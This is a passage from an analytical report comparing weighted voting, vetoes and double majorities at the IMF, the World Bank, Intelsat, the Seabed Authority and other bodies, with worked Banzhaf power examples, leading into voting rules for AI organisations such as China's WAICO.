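| Japan | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 54 African members together | 6.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| A member with a negligible quota | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

Restoring basic votes to their founding level would double the smallest members' votes but raise Africa's total by less than a fifth. It would also reduce the voting shares of China and India, whose economies have outgrown their quotas. If basic votes made up 14.3% of all votes, the United States would barely keep its veto, so Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques treat that share as the ceiling.

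Quotas also determine how much a member can borrow and how many SDRs it receives when the IMF distributes them. Changing quotas to correct voting shares therefore also changes how much members pay in and can borrow. Colodenco and colleagues suggest separating these functions, though they consider this one of the more ambitious reforms.

### The quota formula

The members agreed on the current quota formula in 2008. It combines four measures:

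- **GDP (50%)**, averaged over three years. Market exchange rates count for 60% of this measure and purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries, for 40%.
- **Openness (30%)**, the yearly average over five years of the money a country receives from abroad and pays abroad, leaving out investment and lending.
- **Variability (15%)**, how much those receipts and net flows of capital fluctuate, as a sign that the country may need to borrow.
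- **Reserves (5%)**, the country's official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets.

With each measure expressed as a share of the world total, the calculation is

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

and the results are then scaled to add up to 100%. The exponent slightly favours small economies. If one member's weighted total is 100 times another's, its calculated quota is only about 79 times as large.

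Countries negotiate their actual quotas, which differ widely from the calculated ones. According to Colodenco and colleagues' figures, China produces more than 18% of the world's output at purchasing power parity and Japan 3.5%, yet Japan has slightly more votes. Advanced economies have 60% of the votes but little more than 40% of output.

If the IMF redistributed all quotas strictly by its formula, the American share of votes would fall to 13.99% and the Chinese share would rise to 13.84%. The United States, which approved the formula, would lose its veto. It has kept the veto partly because members normally apply the formula only to newly created quotas.

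The poorest members have little reason to want the quota formula applied strictly either. Many would lose quota shares because their economies have grown slowly, and sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America are among the regions that would lose votes. An AI equivalent would face the same difficulty, since governments can work out who would lose before they agree to it.

### Half, 70% and 85%

The IMF takes ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast. Some financial and disciplinary decisions, such as setting the basic interest rate on loans or suspending a member's voting rights, need 70% of all votes. Changes to quotas need 85%. Amendments to the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, need 85% of the votes and the agreement of three fifths of the members.

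Advanced economies are only about a fifth of the members, but they can pass any ordinary decision if they vote together. They need votes from other members to pass decisions that require 70%. Blocking one of those decisions takes more than 30% of the votes. The three largest members, the United States, Japan and China, have 28.7% between them, so they would need a fourth member to block one.

When a decision requires 85% of the votes, members with more than 15% can block it. The United States can do this alone, and Japan, China and Germany can do it together, with about 17.5%. The African members don't have enough votes to block a decision by themselves, but with China and India they would have about 15.6%, which is just enough.

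The United States can veto changes that would remove its veto, because redistributing quotas requires 85% of the vote. Colodenco and colleagues quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista Jr. as saying that "veto power is used to protect veto power." No other member can block such a change alone. The veto does not let the United States pass proposals by itself, and it can be outvoted on decisions that need only a simple majority.

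### Shares and votes at the World Bank

The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, gives each member basic votes plus one vote for every share it owns. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) traces how basic votes shrank from more than 10% of the total to 2.8% as the Bank kept issuing shares to selected members without adding basic votes. Reforms that began in 2008 partly reversed the decline, and basic votes now make up 5.55% of the total.

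The Bank's formula gives GDP a weight of 80% and contributions to the International Development Association, its fund for the poorest countries, a weight of 20%. A state can therefore earn a claim to more votes by giving money away, somewhat as at the GEF. As at the IMF, the formula is only a benchmark. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) compares it with actual shareholdings and finds 45 members under-represented and 144 over-represented. (The committee consists of ministers who advise the Bank and the IMF.)

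Most of the 144 are not powerful. Low-income countries together have about 2% of the votes, and many small states count as over-represented because their economies are tiny. The large anomalies are among countries with more votes. India has fewer votes than either Britain or France, as Vestergaard and Wade point out, although its economy is larger than theirs combined at purchasing power parity.

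Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, as at the IMF. Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, lists the main exceptions:

| World Bank decision | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Increase the Bank's capital | 75% of votes |
| Add seats to the Executive Board | 80% of votes |
| Amend the Articles of Agreement | three fifths of members, with 85% of votes |

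The United States had 16.4% of the votes in 2004 and still has more than 15%, so it can veto amendments. Other members are protected by *pre-emptive rights*, which let each existing shareholder buy enough of any new shares the Bank issues to keep its percentage. Vestergaard and Wade argue that these rights effectively give every shareholder a veto over the dilution of its own share. Japan, for example, could refuse to let China's share grow at its expense.

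The amendment rule is already a double majority of states and weighted votes, much like the GEF's. With 189 members, an amendment needs the support of 114, so any 76 can block one, however few shares they own. But this protects small states only against treaty amendments, not in votes on loans or capital increases.

### Why 49 votes can be worth no more than one

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to how often its vote matters. Suppose that states A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and that a decision needs 51. Calculating the *Banzhaf index* involves listing every combination of members that can pass a decision and noting which members each combination needs in order to pass it.

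| Winning combination | Votes | Members it could not do without |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

Each entry in the last column is a *swing*. A has three swings, while B and C have one each. A member's Banzhaf index is its share of all swings, so A has 60% of the power and B and C have 20% each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote because A can win with either of them, and B and C together have only 50 votes, too few to win without A.

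If the threshold rises from 51 to 52, A and C can no longer win together. A and B then each have half the power and C has none, though each state holds as many votes as before. If the threshold rises to 100, each state has a veto and a third of the power.

A member can even gain power by losing votes. If A and B each give one vote to C, the three states have 49, 48 and 3 votes. With the threshold back at 51, any two of them can win, so each has a third of the power. B's power rises from 20% to 33% despite the lost vote, because A is no longer indispensable. At the IMF, the Second Amendment to the Articles cut the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their Banzhaf power, according to work by Dreyer and Schotter cited in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025).

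### How much power the United States has at the IMF

The 191 members can combine in about 3 × 10^57 ways, too many to list. Leech used new algorithms in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* to calculate the index for the members' votes in 1999. The United States had 17% of the votes but considerably more of the power over ordinary decisions. Leech and Leech (2003) found that weighted voting increased American power at the expense of every other member.

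Under weighted voting, a large state's power can exceed its share of the votes. In a hypothetical body with 100 votes, one large state has 16 and 84 small states have one each. If a decision needs 51 votes, the large state's vote decides the result in about 92% of the ways the small states can divide, because in most of them the small states split fairly evenly. The large state's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, is about 36%, more than twice its share of the votes.

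If the threshold rises to 85, the large state gains a veto, since the small states have only 84 votes between them. But its Banzhaf index falls to less than 2%. To pass a proposal, the large state would need the support of 69 of the 84 small states, and only about one combination of small states in a billion includes that many, so it can hardly ever get its own proposals passed.

Leech found the same pattern at the IMF, where the 85% threshold sharply reduces American power as the index measures it. Leech concludes that the threshold badly weakens the IMF's ability to make decisions and makes it harder for the United States to get policies adopted. Leech recommends simple majorities for all decisions, with new weights that give each member its intended share of power.

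The United States would do better under a simple majority if it wanted to pass a programme of changes. On quotas, though, it has mostly wanted to keep its present position, and a veto is better for that. The index hides this difference because it combines the ability to pass decisions and the ability to block them into one number.

Critics also object that the index leaves out preferences and alliances. It counts every combination of members equally, although some governments nearly always vote together and others almost never do. In the three-state example, if A and B are close allies, C never matters. If A and B are enemies, A can win only with C's help, and C can demand a lot in return. The index gives C 20% in both cases.

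Defenders of the Banzhaf index usually reply that it deliberately leaves out alliances because it is meant to measure the voting rules alone. Alliances shift, while a treaty may last for eighty years, so people designing a voting rule should want to know how it distributes power before they know who will side with whom. That is a good reason to use the index to compare rules, but a poor reason to use it to predict votes. The reply is also weaker where the same split is likely to recur for decades, as between the IMF's richer members and its borrowers. If the advanced economies always voted together, their 60% of the votes would decide every ordinary decision, and the other members would have no power over those decisions, whatever their Banzhaf scores.

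The Executive Board handles most business, and many of its directors represent a group of countries and cast all the group's votes together. *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF* models this system and finds that it gives some smaller European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands, disproportionate power. A country with a large share of its group's votes can often determine how the director casts all of them.

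Formal votes are rare at both institutions. Jakobeit quotes John Maynard Keynes, one of the IMF's founders, who predicted in 1943 that voting power would probably not matter much in practice. But Vestergaard and Wade's interviews with World Bank directors and staff suggest that voting shares strongly influence negotiations, including the president's judgement of whether the directors have reached a consensus.

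### Two IMF reviews without a change in shares

The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years. Members last agreed to redistribute them in 2010, and that agreement took effect only in 2016. Ranck and Smith, in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, attribute much of the delay to the US government, whose executive and legislature took five years to agree on it.

The 16th review ended in December 2023 with a 50% increase in every member's quota, which left the shares unchanged. Even this increase has been slow to take effect. In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration asked Congress to approve it, but the United States had not ratified it by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the IMF and World Bank. In May the IMF issued *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), a paper on giving members more time to consent. A large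 member can therefore vote for a quota increase and then delay it by not ratifying it.

The 17th review is due to finish in 2028. The IMF's governors had asked for possible approaches to redistribution, including a new formula, by June 2025. The Diriyah Guiding Principles (IMF, 2026) record that in April 2026 the members had still only agreed to work on a formula. The principles call for gradual reform that reflects members' positions in the world economy and protects the quota shares of the poorest. They also rule out "excessive change" in any member's share, up or down, in a single review.

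That last condition probably matters most, because it would be hard to reconcile with moving China from 6% to almost 14% of the votes in one step, or with a sudden loss of the American veto. The principles contain no target shares and no definition of "excessive", so a government can endorse them without accepting any particular loss. The IMF's ministerial committee endorsed them in April, in a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Finance. The G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, welcomed them and asked for timely progress.

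Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques propose a quota formula that they think could pass. It uses only GDP, weighted at 85%, and variability, weighted at 15%, and it lowers the exponent from 0.95 to 0.903, which helps small economies. Developing countries other than China would go from 32% to 36.2% of quotas. China would gain substantially but stay below 15% of the votes, and the United States would keep more than 15%. They chose this formula partly because it preserves the American veto, reasonably assuming that the United States would block one that did not.

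In October 2026 the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24 wanted protection for small members, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026). Members have not yet agreed on a new formula.

### The World Bank's review falls short

The World Bank last made a big reform to its shareholding in 2010 and has reviewed it every five years since. Together with a smaller change in 2008, that reform moved 4.59% of the votes to developing and transition countries, which brought them to 47.19%. Vestergaard and Wade argue that progress has been slow since then because the United States has resisted a larger Chinese share, Japan has been determined to stay ahead of China, and European governments have been reluctant to give up their seats.

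Some of the richer shareholders also pressed for change. At the Development Committee in 2025, the British minister Baroness Chapman (2025) asked for more voting power for low-income countries and for concrete proposals by the following spring. Civil society groups wanted a shift in votes and more seats for Africa, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank Shareholding Review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025).

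The Bank's directors examined 17 simulations. In most, the Bank would issue new shares, usually with protection for the smallest poor countries, and in one it would raise basic votes from 5.55% to 8%. Neither approach had enough support, according to the Development Committee's report of April 2026. New shares needed 75% of the votes and a rise in basic votes needed 85%. The 2020 review had also ended without enough support for new shares.

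The directors agreed on training for board officials, five more places on a secondment programme, permanent research analysts for the largest constituencies and a working group on low-income countries, none of which changes how votes are distributed. Vestergaard and Wade had described a worst case of stalemate and a slightly better one of symbolic reform, and the outcome lies somewhere between the two. According to the Development Committee (2026), ministers "acknowledged" the report.

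The directors still have to decide what to do with shares that members were offered after a 2018 capital increase but did not buy. The G-24 wants to discuss this issue (*Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development*, 2026). The next full review is due in 2030.

### A double majority for projects and staff

In 2003 Germany's development ministry suggested a double majority for the World Bank, inspired by the Global Environment Facility (GEF). Some decisions would need a majority of shareholders' votes and a separate majority of developing countries. The ministry then commissioned Jakobeit to work out how this might operate.

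The proposal covered only projects and staffing. It left finance and general strategy under the existing rules because of an objection from the creditors' side. The Bank raises money by selling bonds, and its AAA credit rating lets it borrow and lend cheaply. The objection is that if the Bank's borrowers could control its finances, investors might fear lax lending and charge the Bank more, which would make its loans more expensive for those borrowers.

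Jakobeit answers that several regional development banks already require special majorities of their regional members without apparent harm to their finances. The Inter-American Development Bank requires them for capital increases and the choice of president, which are much more important decisions than those on projects and staff. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because that bank's regional members include the United States, so a majority of regional members is not the same as a majority of borrowers.

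A double majority adds a second requirement for approval, so borrowers could block decisions but could not approve a bad loan that the main shareholders opposed. Blocking a loan leaves the Bank's money where it is, but blocking a capital increase or a rise in interest rates could weaken the Bank. The creditors' objection is therefore reasonable for financial decisions but fairly weak for individual projects.

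This also makes the proposal less useful to borrowers. Developing countries seldom complain that the Bank lends them too much, and Jakobeit notes that many of their directors mainly want to get controversial projects approved. A power to block loans would not help them get loans that the large shareholders oppose. Borrowers might use it to bargain over conditions or to object to one another's projects. They would probably gain more from a veto over senior appointments, since appointees shape every later proposal.

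The Bank's constituencies also caused a practical problem. Eight of its 24 directors in 2004 represented both industrialised countries and developing or transition countries, and each director had to cast the group's votes as a unit. Jakobeit proposed that these eight should vote twice, once with each side. A decision would then need a majority of the 13 directors voting for industrialised countries and a majority of the 19 voting for the others. Although the GEF inspired this scheme, it is closer to the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities.

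A permanent change would need an amendment, so Jakobeit suggested a two-year trial to win over doubters. During the trial, the board would use the second majority as an extra test of whether it had a consensus. Reactions to the German idea had been lukewarm, and the Bank did not adopt it.

### Count and account

The game theorists Barry O'Neill and Bezalel Peleg proposed a more general rule, "voting by count and account". A proposal needs both a majority of members, counted equally, and a majority of the weighted votes. Like the GEF's rule, this rule does not divide members into groups.

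If the IMF used a double majority, a proposal would need the support of 96 of the 191 members and more than half of the weighted votes. The advanced economies have enough weighted votes, but they number only about 38 and would have to persuade another 58 states. The remaining members make up a majority of the membership but hold only about 40% of the weighted votes, so they would need the United States, or perhaps Japan and Germany together, to join them.

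If this rule replaced the 85% threshold, the United States would lose its veto. If it applied only to ordinary decisions, small states would gain the power to block them, and the United States would keep its veto on quotas and amendments. The creditors' objection would then be stronger, because 96 small members with only a few percent of the weighted votes could block a financial decision.

In the 2025 shareholding review, the World Bank's directors discussed requiring a double majority only for appointing the president. According to the Development Committee's report, other development banks have such a requirement, and it would not affect the Bank's lending or credit rating. The report notes some openness to considering the idea further, but the change needed an amendment backed by 85% of the votes, and its supporters fell short of that.

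## Which voting rules have governed a shared technology?

Intelsat and the International Seabed Authority had to decide how states would use a technology that only some of them possessed, whereas the Multilateral Fund, the GEF and the World Bank decide how to spend money. Intelsat ran the first global network of communications satellites, which the United States could have built by itself. The Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond any state's waters, which few countries have the equipment to do. The United States joined Intelsat but has stayed out of the Authority, and the voting rules explain only part of the difference.

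### Intelsat's interim rule

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and western European states founded Intelsat in 1964 under a temporary treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a share of the estimated $200 million cost and held a matching share of the satellites and the votes. Negotiators set the shares by expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic.

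The American share was 61.0%. It belonged to Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 US law, which also managed the system. (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which suggests copying Intelsat for AI, puts the share at 60.1%, but the treaty's list adds up to 100% only with 61.0%.)

The governing committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, it took ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could outvote all the other members together. Fourteen listed matters needed more votes, among them the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the price of using the system. Out of a total of 100 votes, a proposal on one of these matters needed at least 12.5 more than the largest member held. If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for some of these matters, mainly those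 needed to get the first satellites working.

The difference between a margin of 12.5 votes and one of 8.5 determined whether the United States needed European support. Australia had 2.75 votes, Canada 3.75 and Japan 2.0, which makes exactly 8.5. The Europeans had the other 30.5 votes outside the United States. At the higher margin, a proposal needed 73.5 votes. Blocking it took more than 26.5, which the Europeans had if they voted together. After 60 days, a proposal needed only 69.5 votes, and blocking it took more than 30.5. The United States could then overrule all the Europeans with the help of Australia, Canada and Japan. According to Forethought, it had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

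Even the higher margin protected the Europeans only while Intelsat was small. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. The American share could therefore fall to about 50.6% (61 × 0.83), still enough to win any ordinary vote. The margin stayed at 12.5 votes, however. Once the newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European allies could supply the whole margin, and the United States could overrule a united Europe without waiting 60 days. (This assumes that the newcomers had representatives on the committee, which took 1.5% of the votes, alone or as a group.)

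### The permanent rule of 1973

The interim treaty committed its members to negotiating a permanent one, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in February 1973. Members had votes on the new Board of Governors in proportion to their actual use of the satellites, but no Governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. The Board shared any excess equally among the other Governors. If its use had entitled the United States to 50% of the votes on a board of 21, each of the other 20 Governors would have gained half a percentage point.

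The 40% was a ceiling, and the American share could fall below it as other countries' traffic grew.

A substantive decision could now pass in either of two ways:

- at least four Governors voted for it, with at least two thirds of the votes between them; or
- all the Governors except three voted for it, whatever their share of the votes.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent the others from reaching two thirds, but a nearly unanimous board could still pass a decision by the second route. The United States therefore needed the support of three other Governors to block a decision. To pass one over the objections of the rest, it needed at least three others who together held 26.7% of the votes.

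| Rule | Could the US pass a proposal alone? | Could it pass one with only Australia, Canada and Japan? | Could all the others overrule the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, ordinary matters | yes | yes | no |
| Interim, listed matters, at the start | no | no | no |
| Interim, some listed matters after 60 days | no | yes | no |
| Permanent, substantive matters | no | only with two thirds of the votes | yes |

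(Under the interim rule, the United States could not even hold a meeting alone. Members with at least 8.5 other votes had to attend.)

Besides the Board, the permanent treaty set up two bodies in which every member had one vote and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The assembly of governments could amend the treaty and discuss general policy, but the Board controlled the satellites, contracts and charges.

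### Why the United States shared control

The United States had the technology and the money to proceed alone, and Comsat ordered the first satellite before the interim treaty existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system and concluded that they couldn't. But a global network needed ground stations in other countries, which required their governments' cooperation. Washington also wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing a system would have been a poor way to gain that influence.

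Forethought describes the bargain as the United States trading long-term influence for speed and early control. The American negotiators expected their technical lead to shrink, so they took a strong position in the interim treaty and promised to renegotiate. They also kept the talks small, partly because they expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. The Americans cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellites in high, fixed orbits, which poor countries could use with simpler ground stations. By the time the permanent rule took effect, Intelsat had covered the globe for more than three years.

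Under the interim treaty, the old rules were to stay in force until a permanent treaty replaced them, so the United States could, at least on paper, have kept its majority by refusing to agree. That it still gave up the majority is decent evidence that a leading state will share control of a technology when it needs partners to use it and can make the first big choices itself. But this is only one case, and it was easy in an important respect, because Intelsat never had to divide votes between rival holders. The Soviet Union stayed outside and launched its own small system in 1971. The committee also took most decisions unanimously, which suggests that the members seldom disagreed badly enough to test the voting rule.

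### Four chambers for the seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining for metals in the deep ocean. Many industrialised states objected to the original terms. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that a second treaty in 1994 substantially changed the mining provisions to meet their concerns. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, regards the new voting rules as necessary to win wider acceptance for the Authority.

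The text, in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), gives most of the decisions on mining to a Council of 36 states. It sorts most of them into four *chambers* according to their interest in the minerals:

- **Consumers:** four states that use or import a lot of them.
- **Investors:** four of the eight states that have spent the most on seabed mining.
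- **Exporters:** four states that export the same minerals from mines on land, at least two of them developing countries.
- **Developing countries:** six chosen for special interests, such as island or landlocked states, together with the developing countries among 18 members elected by region.

Industrialised states elected by region have a vote but belong to no chamber.

The Council tries for consensus first. If it has to vote on a matter of substance, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, which is 24 if all 36 vote. The proposal also fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three consumers, three investors or three exporters can block it even if the other 33 members are in favour.

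The Seabed Council's test is slightly weaker than the Montreal Protocol's, which requires a majority in each group. In the Council, a proposal can still pass if a chamber splits two against two, because the chamber has not opposed it by a majority.

The chambers also avoid a problem that the Montreal Protocol has with China, because a developing country that acquires the technology can move into the group of states that have it. Eligibility for the investor chamber depends on what a state has spent, and the Assembly of all members draws up new lists of eligible states before each election. The membership table in Bräuninger's *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work* shows China and India in that chamber with France and Germany in 1996. A state that qualifies for several chambers may represent only one.

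### Why the chambers are not weighted votes

Bräuninger shows that giving consumers and investors extra votes cannot produce the same results, whatever the weights. Two coalitions could each include all the exporters and all the developing countries, one with consumers 1 and 2 and investors 1 and 2, and the other with consumers 3 and 4 and investors 3 and 4. Both could pass a proposal, since no chamber would have a majority against it.

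If the first coalition gives consumer 1 to the second in exchange for investor 3, both coalitions lose. The first is left with one consumer, so three consumers oppose it, and the second is left with one investor, so three investors oppose it. This could not happen under weighted voting, because the swap leaves the coalitions' combined weight unchanged. If both had enough votes before the swap, at least one must still have enough afterwards.

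Under the chamber rule, extra support from one group cannot make up for opposition from another. Bräuninger argues that this suits an organisation that cannot work without several groups. Investors who stay away might mine without permission, and without the exporters the Authority will struggle to limit the effect of seabed mining on metal prices.

Bräuninger also used data on the positions of 150 states to compare the outcomes the rule would probably produce in the Council of 1996–2002 with those of rules without chambers. Outcomes under the chambers were more likely to be stable and to have the support of the states whose cooperation mattered most. However, the positions came from conference records of 1973–1975, with estimates for states that had not spoken on an issue. The result supports the reasoning behind the chambers, but it comes from a model, not from actual Council votes.

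### Mining plans pass unless the Council rejects them

For individual mining plans, the 1994 Agreement reverses the usual rule by requiring a supermajority to reject a plan instead of to approve it. A company or state submits its plan to the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, which decides by simple majority whether to recommend it. The Council must approve a recommended plan unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the Council makes no decision, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

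If every member votes, opponents need 24 votes to reject a recommended plan, including those of at least three of the four consumers, three of the four investors and three of the four exporters. Any two members of the same four-member chamber can therefore prevent its rejection. A state that sponsors a mining company and sits among the investors needs only one other investor to vote with it.

If the Commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the ordinary rule applies, and the plan's supporters need 24 votes and no majority against them in any chamber. A simple majority of the Commission's experts thus determines which side has to win two thirds of the Council. States that fear damage from mining have much less protection once the experts favour a plan, and a similar default in AI licensing would favour developers.

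The Agreement contains another rule against delay. If a state whose company wants to mine asks for regulations, the Council has two years to complete them. After that, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending plan even if the regulations are unfinished. Nauru's request set a deadline of summer 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but the Authority still had no complete mining code when its March 2026 session closed. The Council's position is that mining should not go ahead without one. A treaty's default rule can evidently lose much of its force when many members dislike the result.

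### Why did the United States stay out of the Seabed Authority?

The 1994 Agreement reserved a seat among the consumers for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States. The US government signed the Agreement and took the seat in 1996 as a provisional member. Provisional membership could not last beyond November 1998, and the Senate has never approved ratification by the two-thirds vote that the US Constitution requires.

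American opponents say the seat gave the United States too little power. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank quoted in *US has permanent seat on ISA but not a veto*, objected that the United States would have no veto of its own, and that other chambers could block rules that American companies needed before they could apply. The United States would indeed have needed the support of two of the other three consumers, which in 1996 were Britain, Japan and Russia, to block a decision.

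The objection is weak for individual mining plans, because the United States and one other consumer could prevent the rejection of any plan the experts recommended. It is also weak for financial decisions. The five largest contributors to the Authority's administrative budget have seats on its Finance Committee until the Authority can fund itself, and that committee decides substantive matters by consensus. The objection is stronger for general regulations, because the power to block a rule cannot make others agree to one. The long delay over the mining code is consistent with the objection, but it does not show that a chamber veto was the cause.

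The Nixon administration itself proposed a system of chambers in 1970, and Britain, France, Germany and Japan accepted the Authority's voting rule although they also had industrial interests to protect. These facts are hard to reconcile with some commentators' view that the United States stayed out because the Authority does not weight votes by economic or technological strength.

Money and control probably mattered at least as much as votes. *Voting in ISA already beset by corruption and vote dilution* includes the argument that membership would put American mining companies under an outside authority, which would charge them royalties and pass the money to other states. A stronger vote would not remove that objection. The 1994 Agreement had already dealt with several related complaints by freeing members from financing the Authority's own mining operation, dropping the limits on production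 and leaving the transfer of mining technology to commercial terms. Because the negotiators changed these provisions together with the voting rule, nobody can say how much the chambers alone did to bring in the other industrialised states.

The United States also had an alternative, because a 1980 law lets it license its own citizens to explore and mine the international seabed, and it has issued such licences. In July 2025 its delegation told the Authority's Assembly that others had made "incorrect legal assertions" about the Convention's mining rules (*U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8*, 2025). CSIS's *The Risks of U.S. Deep-Sea Mining* describes an American effort to speed up mining under national law while the international talks are stalled. Posner and Sykes find the refusal puzzling, since every country gains from orderly mining, but suggest that the United States could hold out for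 better terms while mining was not yet profitable.

The most convincing explanation is that the voting rule was acceptable to the American negotiators but not attractive enough to win over senators who disliked the whole arrangement, and the United States lost little by staying out. With Intelsat, by contrast, the United States needed foreign ground stations and had its own deadline.

### Equal votes for unequal groups

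Other organisations give two groups the same total number of votes, however many members each has. Agreements on commodities such as wheat and coffee did this for exporting and importing countries. Within each group, states that traded more had more votes. Important decisions could require a majority in both groups, which combined a double majority with weighted voting.

If exporters and importers have 1,000 votes each and a decision needs two thirds of each group, an importer with 400 votes can block it alone, despite having only a fifth of all the votes. A large trader therefore gives up little by accepting equality between the groups. The United States joined the wheat agreement as a leading exporter and the coffee agreement as the largest importer. Exporters also needed buyers, and importers needed supplies.

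The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the part of the World Bank Group that insures foreign investors against political risks, balances industrialised and developing countries with *parity votes*. Like the World Bank's basic votes, these come on top of one vote per share and are the same for every member, but MIGA sets their number so that the two groups' totals match. Because there are more developing countries, the extra votes help them more as a group. If the industrialised group has *n*₁ members and *S*₁ shares, and the developing group has *n*₂ members and *S*₂ shares, the number of extra votes that makes the groups equal is

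(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁).

For example, if 20 industrialised countries own 60,000 shares and 120 developing countries own 40,000, each country gets 200 parity votes, and each group has 64,000 votes. A country with 20,000 shares, or 20% of the total, has 15.8% of the votes. Amendments and some other decisions need two thirds of the votes and 55% of the shares, so neither group can pass them alone.

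The United States joined the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) and became its largest shareholder. Voting parity between industrialised and developing countries was probably easier to accept because MIGA insures investments, many of them by companies from industrialised countries, and has no power over what those companies may build. Its rule equalises only the two groups' total votes. When a decision needs a simple majority of all votes, one group can win with a few votes from the other. Requiring a majority in each group would prevent this.

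ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Votes are proportional to contributions, so Europe has about 45% and the other six have about 9% each. If a decision needed more than half the votes, Europe could pass it with any one other member, and the other six could pass it together against Europe.

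But many of the most important decisions require unanimity, including the budget, changes in cost-sharing, the choice of director-general, the admission of new members and amendments to the treaty. Every member even had to agree to adopt the weighted voting system. The United States and China could each accept a 9% share of the votes because each kept a veto over these decisions. They also had no lead to give up, since none of the seven members had a working fusion power station.

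## Which voting rules do AI organisations and proposals use?

China has one of 38 votes in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, which has almost no power over frontier AI. "Intelsat for AGI" proposes an organisation that would have a monopoly on developing frontier AI and would give the United States more than half the votes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

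### Equal votes in Shanghai

Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more had followed by August, when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* listed 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean and 3 in Europe. 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, citing a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, that there were 38 founding members by 9 November.

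China is the only signatory that clearly holds the technology. Hárs (2026) points out in *WAICO emerges* that the United States, the EU's members, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign.

A Council of all the members makes the decisions. According to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras, Article 7 of the agreement requires two thirds of the members to be present and to try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting. The threshold is a share of the members, with no mention of weights, so each member presumably has one vote.

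If only the required two thirds of members attend, a two-thirds majority of them can carry a decision. That is four ninths of all members, or a little under half. The table assumes that nobody abstains.

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes that carry a decision at the smallest meeting | Votes needed if everyone attends | Votes against that block if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
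| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras says that 13 votes can carry a decision when there are 29 members. The correct figure is 14, because 13 of the 20 members at the smallest possible meeting is only 65%.

Abstentions can reduce these numbers. If 26 of the 38 members attend and 11 abstain, only 15 are voting, and ten votes are enough. This assumes that WAICO follows the usual UN convention of treating members who abstain as not voting, though its rules of procedure could differ.

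The organisation may also start with very few members. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first state to ratify, so two more would be enough. Magliveras warns that two of the three members could then hold a meeting and a single vote could decide, though this is true only if the other member abstains, because two thirds of two votes means both. Even if both had to agree, two governments could settle the budget, the procedures and the admission of later members before most signatories had a vote.

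### What the members can decide

WAICO's functions are mostly to help and coordinate. Under Article 3 it works only on civilian AI. Its job is to train people, encourage open-source development, share good practice, match members that need AI services with members that can supply them, and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions lets it license a training run or order a pause.

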